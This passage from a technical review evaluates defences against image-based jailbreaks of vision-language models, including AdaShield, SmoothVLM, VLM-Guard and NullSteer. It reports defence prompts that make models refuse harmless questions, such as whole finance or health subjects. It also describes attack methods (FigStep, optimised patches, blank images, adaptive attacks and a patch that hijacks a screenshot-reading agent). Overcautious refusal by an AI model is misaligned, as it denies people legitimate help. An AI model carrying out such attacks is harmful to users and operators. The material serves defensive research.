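Weng and colleagues also scored the same undefended answers with both GPT-4 and the classifier. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, FigStep succeeded 84% of the time according to GPT-4 and 50.5% according to the classifier. Weng and colleagues suggest that models often describe the harmful words in a picture without carrying out the request, and that GPT-4 counts these descriptions as harmful.

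Other tests found much lower success rates for FigStep. JailBreakV-28K, which used Llama Guard as the judge and different queries, measured 15.5% on LLaVA-1.5-13B. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also measured about 15.5% on a LLaVA-1.5 model, using a judge that requires an answer to be harmful, relevant to the request and reasonably detailed. The starting rate of 70.5% in the AdaShield paper and the size of the improvement therefore depend partly on the judge and the questions.

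Comparisons between defences can be unfair even when a study uses the same judge throughout, because the judge may make more errors under some defences than others. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) examined 28,000 answers to harmless questions, most of them produced under various defence prompts. A keyword judge flagged 7,532 answers as refusals, but the true number was about 138, based on a language model's judgements. Most of the false alarms came from a prompt that made models reason aloud about whether a request was "harmful, illegal, or unethical". A prompt similar to AdaShield-S, but worded differently, caused far fewer.

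### Harmless requests

Over-refusal occurs when a defence makes a model refuse harmless requests or answer them badly. Wang and colleagues measured it with MM-Vet, which tests abilities such as reading text, recognising objects and arithmetic. Few of its questions are close to a forbidden subject.

AdaShield-A's good MM-Vet scores probably come more from the threshold than from the prompts. If an ordinary question resembles none of the stored attacks, the model receives it unchanged. The timings support this explanation. A harmless query took 1.76 seconds without a defence, 1.82 with AdaShield-A and 2.78 with AdaShield-S.

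The prompts can be very restrictive. One learned prompt requires the model to begin any reply to a finance question with "I am sorry" and to refuse to offer suggestions. If a question about how to compare two savings accounts were similar enough to a stored attack, this prompt would stop the model from answering it. Legal, financial and health advice make up three of FigStep's ten subjects, so some of AdaShield-A's advantage over the fixed prompt may come from refusing whole subjects that are forbidden in the benchmark. Many users would not consider that an improvement in safety.

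Tests with harmless requests closer to these subjects found more over-refusal. Guo and colleagues asked models protected by AdaShield-S to describe safe pictures and to answer questions with the harmful content removed. The models often refused both. *SARSteer* (2025) carried defence prompts over to audio-language models and found that the prompts made them refuse borderline harmless requests, although scores on a general test barely changed.

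Even on MM-Vet, the results vary by model. Weng and colleagues found that AdaShield-A lowered the score of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 from 0.31 to 0.15 but improved the scores of four of the other five models. They describe the effect as minimal to positive, which overlooks the LLaVA result.

*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AdaShield and another defence still greatly increased refusals of harmless prompts on several newer models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. By contrast, Nutfullin and colleagues estimated that, across all their configurations, models refused only 0.5% of ordinary questions. Their prompt was milder than AdaShield-S, and their questions came from a general benchmark, so the two findings are compatible.

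### Newer attacks and models

Wang and colleagues tested AdaShield only on open models, although they chose to use prompts partly because of the need to protect web services. Jia and colleagues later tried AdaShield-S on GPT-4o, a commercial model. It reduced FigStep's success rate from 9.7% to 1.3%, the best result among the 13 defences they compared. It was much less effective against MML, whose success rate fell only from 56.6% to 37.9%. MML disguises the request and has the model decode it, so a prompt that tells the model to look for harmful words or objects is of limited use.

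In the same study, FigStep succeeded 4.2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 15.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, without any added defence. AdaShield's strongest results are therefore against an attack that already mostly failed on some commercial models from 2025.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) also found only partial protection when it tested AdaShield on Qwen3-VL-8B. AdaShield reduced the success rate of one set of perturbation-based image attacks, which are outside its intended scope, from 58% to 36%. The 2024 paper on Visual-RolePlay, an attack that uses role-play with a character in an image, likewise found that a generic safety instruction gave much weaker protection.

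A related defence, *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025), also tests the ideas behind AdaShield, though not AdaShield itself. It uses a separate model to sort each input into one of 45 categories, then adds safety rules for that category and an explicit action, such as refusing or redirecting the request. Across five sets of attacks, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 68% to 56%. For FigStep alone, it fell only from 66% to 62%, and on Qwen2-VL it rose from 66% to 86%.

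On LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate was 71% with category rules that specified no action, and 56% once the action was added. This supports AdaShield's third idea, that a defence prompt must specify how to respond. Ren and colleagues measured the rate without relying on refusal keywords. But the rate was 54% with general rules alone, so tailoring the rules to the subject did not help on this model. AdaShield-A may do better because it revises its prompts using the target model's failures, whereas SHIELD's rules are fixed in advance.

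## SmoothVLM and VLM-Guard, defences that change the image or the model's internal states

A defence prompt instructs a model to check a picture for harmful content, which helps when the picture contains readable words or recognisable objects. An optimised patch contains neither and looks to a person like a small square of coloured noise, so the model has little to find. Xiao and co-authors developed two defences that work without such a prompt. SmoothVLM alters the picture before the model receives it, and VLM-Guard alters the model's internal vectors as it processes a request.

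### SmoothVLM's vote over masked copies

SmoothVLM defends against perturbation-based attacks confined to a patch of the image. Sun and colleagues chose patches because they are the most realistic attack on cameras in the physical world, where an attacker can print one and stick it on an object. They made the patches with two existing methods. One brings the model's internal representation of the image close to that of a harmful image, such as a picture of a weapon. The other optimises the pixels directly until the model produces harmful text.

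The defence relies on these patches being fragile. The team took 300 attack images that worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B and altered random pixels inside the patch by blacking them out, swapping their colour channels or giving them random colours. Blacking them out was the most consistent method and, with enough pixels altered, reduced the attack success rate to about 5%.

A defender doesn't normally know where the patch is, so SmoothVLM masks pixels across the whole picture:

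1. Make N copies of the picture and black out a random share p of the pixels in each.
2. Query the model with every copy.
3. Have a language model judge whether each answer gives the attacker what they wanted.
4. Take the majority verdict and return a random answer from those that agree with it.

The third step is harder in practice than in the experiments, where the judge compares each answer with the attacker's target text. The researchers knew that text because they had made the attacks. An operator wouldn't know it, and would need a judge that can recognise a manipulated answer without it.

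### The probability of a successful defence

Let α be the probability that the model answers one masked copy safely. The formula for the probability that the whole defence works is

P = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose which t copies are safe. With ten copies, P is about 0.9999 if α is 0.9 and about 0.83 if α is 0.6. Voting makes the result worse when α is below one half. If α is 0.4, P is 0.37 with ten copies and 0.03 with a hundred.

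The formula counts a 5–5 tie as a successful defence, while the published algorithm counts it as a successful attack. Under the algorithm's rule, the figure for α = 0.6 falls from 0.83 to 0.63. Using an odd number of copies would prevent ties.

Sun and colleagues also give a lower bound for α:

α ≥ (1 − ε − μ) × Pr[the mask covers at least a share q of the patch].

Here q is the share of the patch that the mask must cover to disable it, ε is the chance that the attack survives anyway, and μ allows for the effect of masking the rest of the picture. Suppose a patch has 1,024 pixels, q is 10%, and ε and μ add up to 0.1. Masking 10% of the picture covers enough of the patch only about half the time, so the bound on α is about 0.45, and with ten copies the defence is guaranteed to succeed with a probability of only about one half. Masking 15% almost always covers enough, which raises the bound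 to 0.9 and the guaranteed probability to 0.9999. A defender therefore has to mask noticeably more than q.

Sun and colleagues call SmoothVLM "certifiable", but the guarantee depends on values of q and ε that come from experiments with particular patches. The mathematics does not rule out a patch that withstands masking better. The experiments also measured an average over many images, whereas the formula needs a value of α for each image. If masking always stopped 90% of attack images and never stopped the other 10%, the average would be 0.9, but voting would still let 10% of attacks through.

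### Tests with ordinary and adaptive attacks

The main tests used 300 attack images, all of which worked on the undefended model. SmoothVLM reduced the success rate to between 0% and 5% on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. With the defence, the model's answer matched its answer to the original, unattacked picture in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases. Light masking with few copies sometimes stopped the attack without restoring the correct description.

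The researchers then tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the random masking and optimises the patch to work on average across many masks. Very few of these attacks succeeded, and the optimisation did not reach the level needed for a working attack. Wang and colleagues did not test AdaShield against an adaptive attack of this kind.

Sun and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that adaptive attacks take too much computing time. An ordinary attack takes about half an hour on one processor, and they estimate that an adaptive one takes at least ten times as long. Five hours of computing would not deter a determined attacker, who could also reuse the finished patch.

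They compare processing times in a similar way when they call the defence efficient. Processing ten copies takes less than a minute, while making an attack image takes half an hour. But the attacker only has to make each image once, while the operator has to run ten queries and the judging every time any user sends a picture. The more useful comparison is with older smoothing methods for image classifiers, which can need 100,000 runs per input.

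### Small changes across the whole picture

Sun and colleagues left out attacks that make small changes across the whole picture, partly because they considered purification an adequate defence. Purification tries to remove an attacker's changes before the model processes the image. The team cites DiffPure, a purification method that Weili Nie, Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2022. It adds noise to an image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes.

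However, Sun and colleagues write in their limitations section that SmoothVLM "remains vulnerable" to these attacks and that adaptive versions are extremely hard to stop. An operator could combine purification with SmoothVLM, but Sun and colleagues did not test this, and the purification results they cite come mainly from image classifiers.

*SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026), a later survey that Xiao co-wrote, tested simpler kinds of purification on the vision-language model MiniGPT-4. The researchers attacked the model with optimised images and 40 harmful instructions. They tried JPEG compression (which discards fine detail), a neural network that restores images, and a safety filter that checks the model's answers. The table gives attack success rates.

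| Largest change to a colour value (out of 255) | No defence | JPEG | Restoration network | Safety filter | Filter and JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70% | 22.5% | 30% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 32 | 80% | 25% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 64 | 47.5% | 35% | 37.5% | 5% | 5% |
| No limit | 85% | 32.5% | 52.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

Purification alone left between a fifth and a half of the attacks working, even though the attackers had not adapted to it. Most of the combined defence's effect came from the filter. Adding JPEG changed the result by at most two answers out of 40, too few to show a benefit. All the instructions were harmful, so the test doesn't measure how many harmless answers the filter would block. The results also provide little evidence about DiffPure, a stronger method than JPEG, because it was not tested.

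JPEG compression did better against attacks that make LLaVA-1.5 give a fixed answer when a trigger appears. It reduced their success rate from 15% to zero for small patches in the corners of the picture and from 96% to zero for changes across the whole picture. Compression takes much less computation than ten queries, so it would be a useful baseline for SmoothVLM.

Randomised copies of an image also give some protection against attacks outside SmoothVLM's intended scope, but less than SmoothVLM reported for patches. In *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested JailGuard, which perturbs the input image several times and checks how much the answers differ. Against unlimited changes to the whole image, JailGuard reduced attack success from 54% to 28% on MiniGPT-4, from 76% to 15% on Qwen2-VL and from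 54% to 17% on LLaVA-1.5, but it made the models about nine times slower.

### The blank-image experiment

Attackers can weaken the safety of some models with a blank image, without optimising any pixels. *VLM-GUARD* (2025), which Xiao co-wrote, reports a test of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 harmful requests, first as text alone and then with a blank image. The attack success rate rose from 15% to 34%. For 100 requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts, it rose only from 42% to 46%, which could be chance.

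This fits the JailBreakV-28K result that the type of image hardly mattered, since Luo and colleagues used only prompts that had already worked on text-only models.

Newer models do not all respond to a blank image in the same way. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, repeated the blank-image test with 100 requests per condition. They measured how often models refused harmless requests that sound harmful, such as questions about privacy or self-harm, and how often harmful requests succeeded.

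| Model | Refusals of harmless requests, text → blank image | Success of harmful requests, text → blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B also became 39 percentage points less safe, which supports the finding in *VLM-GUARD*. But on three of the four commercial models, the blank image increased refusals, and the main problem was over-refusal. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, also refused about 30 points more of the harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black image than with a white one, although neither image contains any information about the request.

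Disguised requests complicate the conclusion from JailBreakV-28K. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in four disguised forms and gave them to Qwen3-VL-8B with and without the blank image. The image lowered the jailbreak success rate by 10 and 12 points for two forms and appeared to raise it by 10 points for another. An image can therefore still affect a jailbreak on a newer model, but whether it helps or hinders depends on how the attacker writes the text.

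### How VLM-Guard finds and uses a safety direction

*VLM-GUARD* attributes LLaVA's weakness to the modality gap, in which image and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions of a model's representation space. In a two-dimensional plot of LLaVA's internal states, harmful and harmless text requests form largely separate groups, and adding a blank image makes the groups less distinct. The plot is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because it shows only two of several thousand dimensions and the experiment did not vary the size of the gap to see whether safety changed with it.

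The defence uses the language component's own distinction between harmful and harmless text. It works out a safety direction as follows:

1. Collect pairs of harmful and harmless "How to" questions. Xiao and co-authors used 64 of each.
2. Record the language component's internal vector at the last word of each question.
3. Subtract the harmless vector from the harmful one in each pair and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix A.
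4. Apply singular value decomposition, which factors the matrix as A = UΣVᵀ.

The first column of V is the direction in which the differences are largest overall. For example, if two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the first direction is (1, 0), because both first coordinates are large and the second coordinates have opposite signs. The real vectors have thousands of coordinates, and the method keeps the first m directions.

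A gate then triggers the intervention only if the request's vector has a positive component along the first direction, which the designer must orient so that positive values indicate harm. Zero is a convenient threshold, but it isn't guaranteed to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

The paper gives two formulas for changing the vector h. With S as the matrix that extracts the component of a vector in the safety directions, they are, in simplified form:

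- Removal: h′ = h − hS
- Steering: h* = h + αghS

Here α is the strength of the intervention (not the probability in SmoothVLM's formula), and g is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. When α is positive and the gate is open, the steering formula amplifies the safety component, while the removal formula deletes it. If h is (2, 1) and the safety direction is (1, 0), removal gives (0, 1), while steering with α = 1 gives (4, 1). Applying them in sequence doesn't help, because removal leaves no safety component to amplify. They agree only if α is −1 and the gate is open. The paper does not specify how they combine, so another team could not reproduce the method from the text alone.

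### Results and limits of VLM-Guard

The experiments compared VLM-Guard with two defence prompts on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with Llama Guard as the judge. The self-reminder prompt tells the model to act responsibly, and the goal priority prompt tells it to put harmlessness before helpfulness. The last column covers requests that make sense only with both the picture and the text.

| Defence | Plain, text only | Jailbreak, text only | Plain, blank image | Jailbreak, blank image | Needs the picture |
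|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 42% | 34% | 46% | 72% |
| Self-reminder | 12% | 38% | 32% | 41% | 10% |
| Goal priority | 10% | 19% | 24% | 35% | 13% |
| VLM-Guard | 4% | 6% | 6% | 7% | 6% |

VLM-Guard had the lowest rate in every column and nearly eliminated the effect of the blank image. Its advantage was largest on jailbreak prompts. On requests that need the picture, a simple reminder did almost as well, with a rate of 10% compared with 6% for VLM-Guard. With 100 requests, that difference could easily be chance.

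The evidence is also limited in other ways. Xiao and co-authors tested one model, with 100 instructions in each condition, and the jailbreak set used only five prompts with 20 instructions each. They did not test the defence against FigStep, optimised images or an attacker who knew about it.

The VLM-Guard evaluation measured answer quality only by perplexity, which is low when another language model can easily predict the text. Perplexity can detect gibberish but not over-refusal, because a polite refusal to explain how to photograph a family trip would also score well. Since VLM-Guard works by pushing the model towards refusing some requests, the lack of a test for over-refusal matters more than the small number of models tested. Unlike AdaShield, the defence also requires access to the model's internals.

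### A steering defence from 2026

Zhu and colleagues designed NullSteer to avoid this kind of over-refusal. VLM-Guard's gate makes a yes-or-no decision about each request. NullSteer instead looks for directions that harmless requests do not use and changes the model's state only in those directions:

h′ = h + λDPh.

P removes the part that lies in the space of the harmless examples, D turns what remains towards refusal, and λ sets the strength of the change. Suppose the harmless examples all lie along the first of two axes. P reduces a harmless request at (3, 0) to zero, so it doesn't move, while a harmful request at (3, 2) keeps its second coordinate and moves in proportion to it.

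The mathematical guarantee covers only requests that lie in the space spanned by the harmless examples. Zhu and colleagues found that general ability stopped improving after about eight examples. Eight vectors span at most eight of the thousands of dimensions in these models, so most new harmless requests will have some component outside that space. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether NullSteer changes how the model handles them.

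NullSteer was tested more broadly than VLM-Guard. When attackers could change an image's pixels without limit, NullSteer reduced attack success from 54% to 7% on MiniGPT-4, from 76% to 13% on Qwen2-VL and from 54% to 10% on LLaVA-1.5. ASTRA, an earlier steering defence, was two or three points behind. Scores on XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble harmful ones, did not fall on any of the three models, and MM-Vet scores changed by less than two points.

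An attacker who knew about NullSteer did somewhat better. At one level of pixel change on MiniGPT-4, ordinary attack images succeeded 14% of the time and images adapted to the defence succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 49% without a defence. The models tested are all from 2024 or earlier, and the results do not show whether steering would help newer models that already refuse more when an image is present.

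### Agents that act on what they see

Xiao's work since mid-2025 includes PRISM, which changes how a model is trained, and the revised *SoK* survey, which argues for protections outside the model. His SaFo Lab lists several 2025 talks on AI agent security. Image attacks are more serious against agents because a manipulated agent can take actions as well as write harmful text.

*AgentHijack* (2026) describes how a patch attack could reach an agent that operates a computer by reading screenshots. A user makes a harmless request for instructions on installing a program, and the agent opens a technical web page on which an attacker controls one image. That image may change the agent's next action. To do damage, the patch must still work when captured in a screenshot, the model must give the answer the attacker wants, software must turn that answer into a command, and the command must run. Tests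 that measure only the model's text output don't cover the later stages.

The survey's case for outside protections starts from a formula for the capacity of a communication channel:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

Sun, Chang and colleagues treat C as the harm an attacker can cause, B as the range of actions the system permits, and S/N as the strength of the attack relative to noise. If S/N is 1,000, halving it reduces C by only about 10%, whereas halving B halves C. They conclude that limiting what a system may do works better than trying to weaken each attack.

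The formula is an analogy, since the survey does not measure these quantities for a real agent. The conclusion follows largely from placing B outside the logarithm. It is easier to accept the practical argument that an agent without permission to run commands cannot install malicious software, whatever a patch does to the model.

The survey's experiments support outside checks but also show their drawbacks. In a test with text messages, one filter stopped nearly all hidden instructions but wrongly flagged 69% of harmless messages. A specially trained detector caught every attack with 1% false alarms. Against FigStep, the survey's "safety filter" was a prompt telling the model to refuse certain subjects, so the result supports a defence prompt like AdaShield's, not a limit on the system. When this prompt was combined with text recognition, FigStep still succeeded 20% of the time on MiniGPT-4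 and 14% on GPT-4o, although the survey's main text gives a figure of about 8%.
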